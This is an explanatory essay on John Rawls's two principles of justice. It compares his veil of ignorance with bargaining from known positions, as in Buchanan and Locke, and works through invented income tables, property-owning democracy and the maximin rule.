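# Rawls's two principles of justice, and whether fair rules can be set only after the initial distribution is given

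## Whether fair rules can be chosen before anyone's position is settled

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) argued that fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in it. Card players are in a similar position when they set the rules before the deal, because a player who wants aces to count high does not yet know whether that will help. After the deal, each player knows which rules suit his or her own cards, so an argument about the rules easily becomes an argument about who wins. The same can happen in a society, where people in very unequal positions need rules for taxes, property, votes and schools. Rawls thought that people who did not know their place would choose two principles, one securing equal basic liberties and one limiting economic inequality. A rival view holds that people can agree on fair rules only after the initial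 distribution, when each knows what he or she has.

Rawls was arguably the most important political philosopher of the twentieth century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. In his youth, his two younger brothers died in successive years of diseases they had caught from him, and the same entry suggests this as a possible source of his strong sense that fortune is arbitrary. In the 1999 revised edition of his main book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls says he aims to work out a systematic alternative to utilitarianism, the view that a society is just when its main institutions produce the greatest satisfaction, summed over all its members. Hume, Adam Smith, Bentham and Mill had built utilitarianism into a large and refined theory. Rawls thought their critics had pointed out its awkward results without constructing a rival theory.

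Rawls saw why utilitarianism attracts people. A sensible person will accept a loss this year for a larger gain next year, and it seems natural for a whole society to weigh some members' losses against others' gains in the same way. But a person who saves for next year enjoys the gain himself, while in a society the losses and gains fall on different people. The utilitarian principle itself allows taking away the liberty of a few if the many gain enough from it. Utilitarians answer that such sacrifices hardly ever raise the total in practice, so a wise society will protect liberty strictly. Rawls accepted that this is usually so, but he objected that liberty is then protected only because doing so produces a larger total.

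Rawls makes a social contract argument, which justifies a political arrangement by showing that people would agree to it from some suitable starting point. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that rational people living without a government would authorise an absolute ruler to keep the peace, and John Locke argued in 1690 that they would refuse one. Rawls kept the method, but his parties choose principles of justice rather than set up a government or join a society. Citizens can then use those principles to judge any constitution or economic system. He never supposed that anyone had actually made such an agreement.

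The principles apply to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions, such as the constitution, property law, markets and the family. He starts there because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone could have earned or deserved anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to making the rules of a game fair and then leaving people free to play. The comparison is imperfect for card games, because the rules of whist don't affect who gets the ace of spades, while inheritance law and the school system strongly affect who starts life with money and training. The basic structure therefore partly determines people's starting positions as well as the rules they live under.

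### Why it matters what people start with

Rawls argues that leaving distribution to the market does not avoid this question, and his argument uses the economic idea of efficiency. A distribution is efficient, or Pareto optimal (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Suppose two people share ten apples and each always wants more. Splits of five and five, nine and one, and ten and none are all efficient, because any apple the second person gains must come from the first. The only inefficient splits are those that leave some apples undistributed.

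A stock of apples is fixed, but people who work together produce more than they could apart, and how much they produce depends on the rules. Rawls argues that even so, a society will have many efficient arrangements to choose from. Under some conditions, for example, serfdom is efficient because nobody can reform it significantly without making the landowners worse off. Under the same conditions, a system of free labour may also be efficient, since any change to it would hurt the free labourers. Few people would call both systems just, so a society needs some standard besides efficiency to choose between them.

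Economic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, a competitive market reaches one of many efficient outcomes. Which one it reaches depends on the initial distribution, meaning who holds which talents, wealth and social advantages when a set of rules begins to apply. Two societies with the same market rules but different initial distributions will therefore reach different outcomes, and efficiency alone gives no reason to prefer either. Rawls concludes that anyone who calls the market's outcome just must also be ready to defend the initial distribution.

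Fair rules are hard to choose before anyone's position is settled, because people's starting positions already have a history. Today's wealth is the accumulated result of accidents, luck and earlier distributions of talent, which social circumstances helped some people to develop and kept others from developing. Unlike a card game, a society has no moment when nobody holds anything, and children are born into a distribution that has been forming for centuries. Anyone who says that fair rules must come "before the deal" or "after" it therefore needs to explain what "the deal" means when there was never a first one.

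### Three views about the deal

The claim that fair rules can be set only after the initial distribution is given has at least three interpretations, which lead to different politics.

The distribution-first claim is that fair rules can be agreed only once the initial distribution is given and known. Its clearest source is the economist James Buchanan, in the chapter "Constitutional Contract" of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), available on Econlib. He imagines people without law, whom he does not assume to be equals, producing, raiding and defending until their holdings settle down. Until then, he writes, "there is no basis from which persons can negotiate contracts". Buchanan offers this mainly as an account of how law could arise among self-interested people. It becomes a claim about fairness only with the further premise that rules are fair if everyone accepts them from their actual position.

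Rawls's own view can sound similar, because he too wants rules for people who start out unequal. He does not think it unjust that some people are born with more talent than others, or into richer families. These are facts of nature and birth, and justice concerns what institutions do about them. The people who choose his principles know that such differences exist, but not where they themselves stand. Rawls calls this condition the veil of ignorance, and the imagined meeting at which it holds the original position. He explains the need for it with an example about taxes. A man who knew he was rich might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. If neither knew his wealth, neither would have a reason to tailor the rule to his own advantage.

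For Rawls, "before" therefore refers to a restriction on reasoning, not a point in time. He writes that anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing for principles under its restrictions. This means leaving out every reason that would appeal only to someone who knew their own place in society. Even a citizen of an old and very unequal country can do this.

Locke's contract shows what may happen without a restriction on what the parties know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Locke's parties begin with equal political rights but know their wealth, sex, race and occupation. Locke assumes that most of them would rationally give up their equal share of political power in return for the benefits of government. This produces a state in which only a small class of propertied white men vote and hold office. Everyone has consented, and the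 consent may be sensible for people with little to bargain with. Rawls and the defenders of bargaining from known positions disagree about whether this consent makes the arrangement fair.

The corrective claim is that fair rules must make up for the actual unequal distribution. Rawls discusses a version of it called the principle of redress, citing the philosopher Herbert Spiegelberg's article "A Defense of Human Equality" (1944). The principle says that because inequalities of birth and talent are undeserved, society should somehow compensate for them. It might mean spending more on the schooling of less gifted children than on that of gifted ones, at least in the early years. Rawls gives the principle some weight but does not adopt it. He does not think society should try to even out handicaps as if everyone had to compete on equal terms in the same race. He would allow extra schooling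 for the gifted only if it improved the long-term prospects of the worst off.

A tax on large inheritances shows how the three views differ. If fair rules can be set only after the initial distribution is given, the heir enters the negotiation owning the fortune, and the tax needs the heir's agreement. Rawls would ask which tax people would choose if none of them knew whether they were heirs. A defender of redress would tax the fortune because the heir did nothing to deserve it.

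### Games and cards in the argument

Comparisons with cards and other games recur in this literature. The economist Frank Knight, who taught Buchanan, made one of the best known in 1947, and *A Constitutional Approach to Taxes and Transfers* (Niskanen, 1986) starts from that passage. Knight held that the problems of social ethics, like those of play, involve both obeying the rules and improving them to get a better game. He said each party must "play his own hand" as well as possible, or there is no game. He thought it self-contradictory to demand strictly equal results, since a game with a guaranteed draw is hardly a game. His ideal game was both fair and interesting.

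*Frank Knight and the Origins of Public Choice*, by Coker and Emmett, shows that Knight found the unequal start that comes from inheritance especially offensive, and that he feared power would become so concentrated that it settled outcomes in advance. Buchanan also disliked inheritance and wanted something close to an equal start, which is hard to reconcile with his 1975 chapter. He also took from Knight the distinction between making the rules of a game and playing under them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people choosing a constitution cannot tell which rules will favour them over a long run of later decisions, so even a selfish person may pick rules that are good for the group. That argument is closer to Rawls than to the distribution-first claim. Buchanan and his colleague Geoffrey Brennan returned to the comparison with games in the preface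 to *The Reason of Rules* (1985), where they complain that most people play the games of law, politics and the economy without understanding how the rules arose or how to judge them.

Rawls's even earlier use of games shows his view changing. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) treated games, trials, markets and systems of property as "practices", activities structured by a system of rules. People complain about the benefits and burdens attached to positions, such as pay and prestige, rather than about the existence of different positions, such as pitcher and batter in baseball. The people choosing principles already take part in these practices and know their own interests. Before hearing any complaint, they agree on the principles by which they will judge all present and future complaints. Since nobody can foresee their later circumstances, each will be wary of proposing a principle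 that happens to suit their present ones.

Uncertainty about the future restrains self-interest less than the veil of ignorance does. A landowner who could count on remaining a landowner would have little to fear from a rule that favours land. In 1958 Rawls dealt with part of this difficulty by assuming that people were similar enough in power and ability that none could dominate the rest. In *A Theory of Justice*, the veil also hides each person's present position from them, so the argument no longer depends on how secure the rich feel.

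The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also used a card game, poker, to argue against Rawls that an agreement nobody actually made cannot bind anyone.

Niskanen calculates how much the moment of choice can matter in money terms. He imagines a person who will receive an income of either $12,000 or $48,000, with equal chances, whatever he does. The average is $30,000. Niskanen assumes that the value of money to this person rises with its square root, so each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. The gamble is then worth the same to him as a certain $27,000, and before he knows which income he will get, he would pay up to $3,000 for a scheme of taxes and transfers that removed the risk. He would pay only $858 to remove a narrower gamble between $20,000 and $40,000, and $5,572 to remove a wider one between $6,667 and $53,333. Niskanen suggests that the narrow gamble could represent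 a person choosing social insurance for his own generation, and the wide one the same person choosing for distant grandchildren. In Niskanen's view, a constitutional rule differs from an ordinary law only in how uncertain people are when they choose it.

Once incomes are known, the person with $48,000 has no risk left to insure against. Niskanen points out that people will then agree on a transfer only if those who would pay for it are benevolent enough, and they may not be. Yet choosing early does not guarantee large transfers. When he assumes that income depends on work, so that taxes discourage effort, the best scheme transfers only 5.4 percent of total earnings, and he thinks more realistic assumptions might leave a constitution with no power to redistribute. His chooser also knows the odds of each income, while people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance do not know even the particular circumstances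 of their own society.

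## Choosing between economic systems by Rawls's two principles

Rawls reworded his two principles several times, and the final wording is in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). Under the liberty principle, all citizens have an equal claim, which nobody can take away, to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties" that everybody can have at once. Under the second principle, social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. The better positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, which means that equally talented and equally willing people have the same prospects whatever their class of origin. The inequalities must also be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society", a condition that Rawls calls the difference principle.

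Rawls ranks the principles by what he calls lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order. A dictionary puts "azure" before "baby" because A comes before B, and later letters count only when the first letters match. Similarly, a society must satisfy the liberty principle before fair equality of opportunity counts, and both before the difference principle counts. Rawls points out that this ranking works only if a society can fully satisfy the earlier principles. If the first principle required a society to maximize total happiness, there would always be more happiness to produce, and the later principles would never apply.

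The order rules out trading liberty for income. A government may not take the vote from a group because its members would block policies that the economy needs. Nor may it excuse students from conscription because doing so fills the army and trains skilled workers efficiently. In Rawls's view, only the defence of the equal liberties themselves can justify conscription. The priority of liberty holds only under reasonably favourable conditions, meaning that a country could run effective democratic institutions if it had the political will, and he did not think this took great wealth. He allowed that a principle of meeting basic needs might have to come before the equal liberties, since people need some minimum before they can understand and use them. In *A Theory of Justice*, he conceded that a lexical order is probably never strictly correct, and offered it as an approximation.

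Rawls imagines people choosing the principles behind the veil of ignorance, then writing a constitution, then passing laws, and then applying the laws to particular cases. They know more at each stage, and by the last they know everything. The liberty principle governs the constitution, which should also guarantee a minimum that covers everyone's basic needs. The second principle governs legislation, because whether an inequality helps the worst off depends on complicated economic facts about which reasonable people will disagree. On Rawls's view, lawmakers therefore need to know how wealth is distributed in their country to write a tax law, but not to choose the principles by which they judge that law.

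### The basic liberties and the worth of a vote

After 1971, Rawls changed the liberty principle more than the second principle. The first edition of *A Theory of Justice* used the singular, "basic liberty", which could suggest that society should maximize something called liberty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised the account in a 1973 review, and Rawls later wrote that no changes in his restatement mattered more than those Hart had forced on him. Rawls replaced "most extensive" with "fully adequate", specified the liberties by a list, and stressed that liberty in general has no priority. A speed limit restricts drivers but none of the listed liberties, so a government needs only a good reason for it. Rawls considered his changes to the second principle merely stylistic. He put fair equality of opportunity before the difference principle, because it takes priority, and left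 out a clause about each generation's duty to save for later ones.

Rawls's list of basic liberties contains freedom of thought and liberty of conscience, political liberties such as the rights to vote and take part in politics, freedom of association, the liberty and the physical and psychological integrity of the person, the rights of the rule of law, and the right to hold personal property. It does not include the right to own factories or land for production, or freedom of contract as defenders of laissez-faire understand it, so a society may limit both for the sake of the second principle.

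One way to draw up such a list is to look at which rights the more successful democracies have historically protected. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know this history, but Rawls says philosophers may use it when they write the principles those people will consider. His other method is to ask which liberties citizens need in order to exercise two capacities: judging whether their society is just, and forming, revising and pursuing their own idea of a good life. Freedom of thought and the political liberties mainly serve the first capacity, while liberty of conscience and freedom of association mainly serve the second.

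Marx and many socialists after him objected that equal liberties are merely formal in a society where the rich control politics. Rawls answered by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. Everyone may have the same right to travel, but a person with more money can do more with it. For most liberties he accepted this difference, because the difference principle already gives the poorest the largest means they could have for using their rights. He made an exception for the political liberties and guaranteed their "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar gifts and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class. He suggested public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and more even access to the media. Such limits somewhat restrict freedom of speech. Rawls accepted this because he held that no basic liberty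 is absolute when it conflicts with another, provided the limits do not restrict the content of what people say.

Rawls singles out politics because it has limited space. Wealthy people who combine to control parties and broadcasting can shut others out, whereas one family's foreign holidays do not stop another family from travelling. He thought that the difference principle alone would probably not prevent this exclusion. He rejected the idea of guaranteeing the fair value of every liberty. Some believers think they have a duty to go on pilgrimages or build magnificent temples, while others need almost nothing to worship. Equalising the worth of religious liberty would mean spending public money on the first group because its religion is expensive, and Rawls expected this to cause deep religious conflict.

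### Who counts as worst off

To apply the difference principle, a society must identify who is worst off. Rawls compares people by their share of five kinds of primary goods, which are useful whatever one's aims: the basic rights and liberties; freedom of movement and free choice of occupation among varied opportunities; the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect. These social bases are public facts that support a person's sense of worth, such as having the same rights as everybody else, rather than the feeling itself, which no government could distribute. Health, intelligence and imagination are useful in the same way, but Rawls classes them as natural goods, which institutions influence but do not directly control.

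Rawls compares people by goods such as rights and income rather than by happiness. Citizens disagree about what makes a life go well, and nobody can observe how far another person's plans have succeeded, whereas rights and incomes are publicly visible. The comparison is also simpler, because the difference principle requires knowing only which group is worst off and which system would be better for that group, while a utilitarian has to know how much each person gains or loses in order to add up the results.

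Rawls first defined primary goods as things any rational person would want, whatever else he wanted. Critics then described ways of life in which one or another of these goods has no use, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty, for example, has no use for income. Rawls kept the list but changed its justification, redefining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life. Someone's lack of desire for income is therefore no longer an objection.

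If everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunities, people's positions differ mainly in income and wealth. The least advantaged are then the income class with the lowest lifetime prospects. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested two ways to define this class: everyone who earns about as much as an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median income. He admitted that either is somewhat arbitrary. He also assumed that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range. This sets aside people with severe illnesses and disabilities, whom many would place among the worst off.

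### A made-up choice between five economies

In this invented example, a country can choose among only five economic systems. It has three income groups of equal size, and the figures are each group's average yearly income, in thousands. Everyone has the basic liberties, except that under system D only property owners may vote.

| System | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
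|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| B' | 12 | 18 | 50 | 26.7 |
| C | 11 | 30 | 90 | 43.7 |
| D | 15 | 30 | 60 | 35 |

The worst-off group has its highest income under D, but the liberty principle excludes D before anyone compares incomes, even if the poor would gladly give up their votes for another 3,000 a year. Rawls says that he orders the principles this way to rule out exchanging political rights for significant economic gains. D is much like the state that Locke's parties would consent to, in which only men who own property vote. For Rawls, the restriction on voting could be justified only if it made the freedom of those without votes more secure, so higher pay cannot justify it.

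Among the remaining systems, the difference principle ranks B and B' first, because their worst-off group gets 12, compared with 10 under A and 11 under C. Ranking by the average would put C first. As the top group's income rises from 10 to 40, the bottom group's rises from 10 to 12, because higher pay covers the cost of training and attracts people to responsible work. As the top income rises from 40 to 90, the bottom income falls to 11. Rawls draws this relationship as a curve that climbs from equality to a peak and then declines, and he says that a society should aim for the peak. Both groups gain until the peak, after which the best off gain at the expense of the worst off. Rawls considered going past the peak a worse fault than stopping short of it. A society whose output had stopped growing could still satisfy the difference principle.

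C still has some appeal, because moving from B to C takes only 1 from the worst-off group and gives the other two a combined 60. Rawls replied that such cases are unlikely to arise in a society that satisfies the prior principles. If the top gains so much and the bottom loses so little, he argued, there must be some way to transfer part of the gains to the bottom. A tax of 2 on the top group in C, paid to the worst-off group, would result in 13, 30 and 88 if it did not discourage work, and every group would be better off than under B. B is therefore the choice under the two principles only because I assumed that no other systems are possible.

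Rawls was also asked about the opposite case, where the best off gain enormously and the worst off gain almost nothing. He relied on competition to limit the gap. With good education for everyone, many more people would qualify for the best-paid work, and no profession could keep its numbers low to raise its fees. He expected the gap to stay within a range that would not strike people as unjust, and he deliberately set no limit on it. He gave no evidence for this prediction beyond this reasoning. He accepted that if competition failed to hold down the incomes of, say, doctors, and nobody could fix the problem, he might have to reconsider the difference principle itself.

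B and B' tie, since their worst-off groups both get 12. Rawls's lexical version of the difference principle breaks such ties by comparing the next group up, and so on to the top. The middle group gets 20 under B and 18 under B', so B is better, although B' has the higher average. Rawls thought this refinement would rarely matter, because if a change from B to B' can bring the best-off group another 10, some of that money can almost certainly go to the worst-off group.

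The difference principle can still rank one system above another when the middle group does worse under it. For example, a sixth system that gave 13, 17 and 45 would rank above B, although the middle group would get 3 less. Rawls expected this to be unusual, because changes that help both the top and the bottom generally help the people in between.

Fair equality of opportunity could also change the result. If B and B' reserved their best jobs for people from expensive schools, while A and C did not, B and B' would drop out before anyone compared incomes. C would then be chosen, because 11 is more than 10. Rawls thought people shut out of good positions would be right to feel unjustly treated, even if the exclusion raised their incomes. They would lose the chance to develop themselves through skilled and responsible work, which he counted among the main human goods. Unequal opportunity is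 acceptable only if it improves the opportunities of those who have fewer.

Another case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that the worst off are not a fixed set of people. Parfit imagined three possible constitutions for India in 1800. The first gives the Indians and the British 100 each, the second gives the Indians 120 and the British 110, and the third gives the Indians 115 and the British 140. The difference principle favours the third, where the lowest figure is 115, yet the Indians, who are worst off under it, would do better under the second. Rawls replied that the difference principle does not appeal to the interests of any named group. It compares the worst-off group under each constitution, and under the second that would be the British, with 110. He also doubted the example, because if each people could do well under some constitution, there should be another in between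 that treats them about equally.

An Indian who knew he was Indian would still have good reason to hold out for the second constitution. That reason counts if people can agree on fair rules only once they know their positions, as the distribution-first claim holds, but Rawls excludes it.

### Four readings of the second principle

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls began with a vaguer version of the second principle, which required inequalities to be "to everyone's advantage" and attached to positions "open to all". He noticed that each phrase has two natural meanings. "Open to all" might mean only that the law lets anyone apply, which he calls careers open to talents, or it might mean fair equality of opportunity. "Everyone's advantage" might mean Pareto efficiency or the difference principle. Combining these meanings gives four kinds of society.

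| | Efficiency | Difference principle |
|---|---|---|
| Careers open to talents | Natural liberty | Natural aristocracy |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Liberal equality | Democratic equality |

Suppose Anna and Beth are equally good at mathematics and work equally hard, but Anna's father is a surgeon and Beth's is a cleaner. Beth's brother Carl finds mathematics difficult. Under natural liberty, the law allows all three to become engineers. Anna's parents can pay for tutors and a long education, so she is much more likely to succeed than Beth. The market then determines what engineers and cleaners earn.

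The system of natural liberty includes equal basic liberties, a competitive market and the same legal access to jobs for everyone. These rules are fair as far as they go, but they apply to whatever initial distribution exists, whether or not it was fair. Through the market, Anna's initial advantage in money becomes an advantage in salary, and perhaps in what her own children start with. Rawls thinks the most obvious injustice of this system is that people's shares depend on factors "so arbitrary from a moral point of view".

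Liberal equality would deal with Beth's complaint by making schools good enough, and limiting great fortunes enough, for her to have the same prospects as Anna. Carl would gain little, because his pay would still depend on what the market offers someone with his abilities. Rawls sees no more reason to let luck in natural endowments settle incomes than luck in class. He also doubts that liberal equality could fully succeed while children grow up in families, since even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a happy home.

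In a natural aristocracy, the difference principle would protect Carl, but nobody would do anything about Beth's lack of tutors. The gifted and well placed could have more only where this helped the poor, an idea Rawls connects with *noblesse oblige*, the duty of the privileged to be generous. He thinks both halfway positions are unstable. A person who objects to Anna's advantage over Beth because nobody chooses their parents will, on reflection, also object to Beth's advantage over Carl, because nobody chooses their talents. That leaves democratic equality, which combines fair equality of opportunity with the difference principle. Beth can compete with Anna, and both can earn more than Carl if the system that pays them more also makes people like Carl as well off as possible.

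Rawls says these considerations only prepare for his official argument, which is about what people would choose in the original position. They have still been very influential.

### Luck, talent and what institutions do with it

The comparison of the three children is weakest in its step from "undeserved" to "in need of justification". People do not deserve their eyesight, yet they have a right to keep it. Rawls agrees, and says that people own their talents, which the liberty principle protects as part of the integrity of the person. He denies, however, that a talented person also has a right to an economic system that pays as much as possible for the talent. Anna may keep her gift for mathematics and use it as she likes, but the salary of engineers depends on schools, patents, contracts and taxes, which a society designs.

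This is why Rawls can call the distribution of natural endowments "neither just nor unjust" and still object to natural liberty. Nobody wrongs Carl if he is worse at mathematics than his sister, but a caste society wrongs people by making facts of birth the basis for belonging to a privileged class. Rawls rejected some writers' argument that human institutions must always be unfair because nature is. He thought it was an excuse for ignoring injustice, because people can change institutions even if they cannot change the facts of birth.

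Rawls describes the difference principle as an agreement to treat the distribution of talents as a common asset. The phrase alarmed many readers, who took it to mean that society owns people's abilities. He later explained that the asset is the differences between people's talents, and compared it to an orchestra. Each musician might have learned any of the instruments, but by each perfecting one, they can together play music that none could play alone. Such differences can benefit everyone if the rules are suitable.

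Rawls also points out that natural endowments are only potential. A child with a fine singing voice needs teachers and encouragement to develop it, and can develop only a few of his or her many possible abilities. The skills that adults bring to the market therefore depend partly on the schools and institutions they grew up with.

Rawls still thinks people can deserve things, though he considers it a truism that they do not morally deserve to be born gifted or rich. When Anna trains for years because the rules promise engineers a certain salary, she is entitled to it, and in a just society she deserves it in that sense. He compares this to sport, where we can say that the losing team deserved to win because it showed more of the skills the game is meant to encourage, while accepting that the other side is entitled to the victory. Because what people are entitled to depends on the rules, it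 cannot be the standard for choosing them.

### Fair bets and fair stakes

Rawls wanted rules that would make any outcome acceptable, so that governments would not have to keep checking who has how much and moving money around until the pattern looked right. He explained this by comparing three procedures. If several people want to share a cake equally, one of them can cut it and take the last piece. This procedure guarantees a result that meets an independent standard, equal shares. A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the court should convict only the guilty, but no procedure reaches the right verdict every time. Gambling has no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, whatever each person ends up with is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice.

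Suppose four friends start with £25 each and bet on coin tosses until one has £70, another £20, another £10 and the last nothing. This division is fair because of how it came about, though nobody could have said beforehand that it was the right one. According to Rawls, its fairness requires that each bet have an average gain of zero, that everyone bet voluntarily, that nobody cheat and that the conditions in which they bet be fair. The friends must also actually make the bets. A thief who left them with the same amounts could not defend himself by saying that the coin might have produced them, since coin tosses could have produced almost any division.

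Natural liberty fails the condition about the surrounding circumstances. Its defenders treat the market as a series of fair bets but do not ask how the players got their stakes. If one friend had inherited £97 and the others had £1 each, honest tosses would not settle whether the result was fair, because it would mostly reflect the inheritance. Democratic equality also leaves the outcome to the procedure, but it requires fair conditions first. Rawls calls this pure background procedural justice.

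Rawls's example of a background rule is the professional basketball draft, in which the weakest teams of the last season choose first among the new players and the champions choose last. This keeps the teams evenly matched. A team that loses its advantage has no grounds for complaint, because the rule is part of the sport. Inheritance taxes and good public schools serve the same purpose in a society, where a long series of fair exchanges can wear away the conditions that made them fair. Citizens know these rules in advance and can plan around them, as they do with ordinary taxes.

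A basketball league that redistributes players every year does not need a perfectly equal first season. Rawls likewise held that a society has no beginning that matters for justice. He wrote that nobody can find out how well off people would be in a state of nature, without law, and that it would not matter if they could. In Buchanan's account, however, people bargain from whatever they hold in that state.

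### Why Rawls preferred property-owning democracy to the welfare state

In the *Restatement*, Rawls judged five kinds of economic system by how they would work if they lived up to their own aims. Laissez-faire capitalism fails because it offers only formal equality of opportunity and does nothing to secure the fair value of political liberties. State socialism with one party and a centrally planned economy fails because it violates the equal basic liberties. Welfare-state capitalism also fails, which surprised readers who had taken *A Theory of Justice* for a defence of it. Liberal socialism and property-owning democracy both pass. Under liberal socialism, society owns the means of production, but firms compete in markets and citizens choose among democratic parties. Rawls borrowed the term "property-owning democracy" from the economist James Meade, and he blamed himself for not having made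 clear how it differs from welfare-state capitalism.

A property-owning democracy and a welfare state both have private firms and markets, but they differ mainly in when institutions act. A welfare state leaves ownership concentrated and, at the end of each period, transfers income to people who have fallen too low. A property-owning democracy uses inheritance laws and schooling to spread wealth, education and skills widely at the beginning of each period, so that more people enter the market with property and skills.

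In the made-up economy B, the three groups end up with 12, 20 and 40. A welfare state might produce these incomes from market incomes of 6, 20 and 46, by taxing the top group and giving the money to the bottom. In a property-owning democracy, people might earn 12, 20 and 40 in the market, without redistribution, because the poorest third own some shares and have learned a trade. The difference principle, applied to the incomes alone, gives no reason to prefer either system.

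Rawls preferred the second for reasons that such figures do not measure. In a welfare state, a small class may own nearly all the productive assets and use them to control the economy and much of politics, which destroys the fair value of everyone else's vote. He also feared that a discouraged underclass would come to depend on welfare and drop out of public life. People who own something and have useful skills can manage their own affairs, and the least advantaged among them are fellow workers who are owed a fair return, rather than objects of pity. Help for those who suffer accidents or unemployment would continue, but it would no longer be the main support for the least advantaged.

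Rawls did not try to prove that the policies would succeed. He called his suggestions rough and intuitive. He left aside whether people would comply with the rules, whether officials could carry them out, and whether the system would produce waste or corruption, although he knew that conservative critics of the welfare state had concentrated on these questions. He therefore concluded only that a property-owning democracy would be just if a country could make it work.

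Rawls did not think that philosophy could settle the choice between property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. In his theory, neither private owners nor workers have a basic right to control the means of production, so he thought the choice should depend on each country's history, traditions and circumstances.

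## Rawls's table of gains and losses: choosing rules before positions are known

Rawls's official argument for the two principles is that people in the original position would choose them over the other leading theories of justice. Their choice depends on how he describes these imaginary people, whom he calls the parties. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, Rawls compares them to trustees, each looking after the interests of one citizen.

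### What the parties know and want

Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know their class, wealth, race, sex, intelligence, strength, religion or aims in life, or whether they enjoy taking risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also know nothing about their own society's history, population or wealth. They do know uncontroversial general facts about economics, politics and psychology, and they know that resources are moderately scarce and that people care more about their own aims than about those of strangers. They can therefore expect disputes over who gets what.

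Rawls assumes that each party wants as many primary goods as possible, which gives people who do not know their aims a basis for choosing, since these goods are useful whatever one's aims. Someone who turns out to want little income can decline it. The parties do not care how they do compared with one another. Rawls likens them to players who each want the highest score they can get, though he adds that the comparison is loose because nobody is trying to win. He also assumes that they feel no envy, because envy tends to make everyone worse off, and he asks only later whether a society that followed the two principles would produce much of it.

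The parties choose from a list of principles that Rawls gives them. It includes his own two principles and two versions of utilitarianism, one maximizing total satisfaction and the other average satisfaction. It also includes perfectionism, which directs a society to promote human excellence in art, science and culture; intuitionism, under which people weigh several principles against one another case by case; and some mixed views that keep the liberty principle but replace the difference principle with average utility. The parties compare the options two at a time and must agree unanimously. They would soon reject the total version of utilitarianism, because it could require a population to keep growing while the average life got worse. Rawls admitted that a fixed list was unsatisfactory because it might omit a better theory, so he can show at most that the two principles are better than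 their known rivals.

Because the parties have the same information and the same aims, any argument that convinces one of them convinces all. They have no basis for bargaining, since none of them knows which terms would be better for them. For the same reason, nobody would propose special rights for people of one skin colour.

Saving for later generations is an exception. The parties know that they all belong to the same generation, so they could agree to save nothing, whatever earlier generations had done for them. The veil does not prevent this, so Rawls had to add another assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the parties in the revised edition choose a rule for saving on the assumption that all earlier generations followed it.

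Rawls expects the parties to think first of equality, since none of them can reasonably expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less. They then notice that some inequalities would make everybody better off, and they allow these because they feel no envy. Because they started from equal shares, the people who gain least have something like a veto. This informal reasoning leads to the difference principle, but Rawls wanted a more systematic argument.

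### Why Locke's parties accept a property qualification

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Locke's contract results in a state where only propertied men vote, and Rawls blamed this on what the parties know about themselves. Suppose ten families live without a government. One owns most of the land and has an income of 30, and the other nine have 2 each. Under a government in which every family votes, the landowner will have 35 and the others 8 each. If only the landowner votes, he will have 60 and the others 5 each.

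Everyone gains under either constitution, so the nine may sensibly accept the second if the landowner refuses the first. He can risk refusing because he would give up only 5 on top of the 30 he already has, while each of the others would go back from 8 to 2. Rawls holds that a division according to this kind of bargaining power, called threat advantage, is not just. If none of the ten knew who owned the land, none would have a reason to reserve the vote for its owner.

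Rawls also had a practical reason for the veil. If people knew everything about themselves and still had to agree unanimously, they could settle only a few obvious cases, and the outcome of the rest of the bargaining would be impossible to work out. He considered parties who know everything but wish one another well, and asked how strong their goodwill should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of deciding whether they should care about others half as much as about themselves, or one-fifth as much. Behind the veil, self-interested people have to consider every position even without goodwill, because they might turn out to be anyone. The veil therefore makes the theory easier to apply, but that alone would be a poor reason for it, since a simple procedure can be unfair, and the main reason for hiding positions is to remove threat advantage.

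### The table and the maximin rule

In a footnote to *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives a table for someone who must choose among three courses of action without knowing which of three circumstances holds. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
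| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Here it selects decision 3, because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the other decisions could bring losses of $700 or $800. Rawls says the two principles are related to this rule because they are what a person would choose for a society in which an enemy would assign that person's place. The parties do not believe they have such an enemy, since that would be reasoning from a false premise.

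The table makes maximin look more natural than it is. If the three circumstances are equally likely, decision 3, which maximin selects, also has the highest average, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. But maximin and the highest average can favor different decisions when the bad circumstance is unlikely. If circumstance 1 has a one in ten chance and the other two are equally likely, decision 2 averages $865 and decision 3 only $680, yet maximin still selects decision 3. In a more extreme case that Rawls himself gives, one option pays either nothing or some number n of dollars, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. When n is 1,000, maximin selects the option that pays a thousandth of a dollar or one dollar over the option that pays nothing or a thousand dollars.

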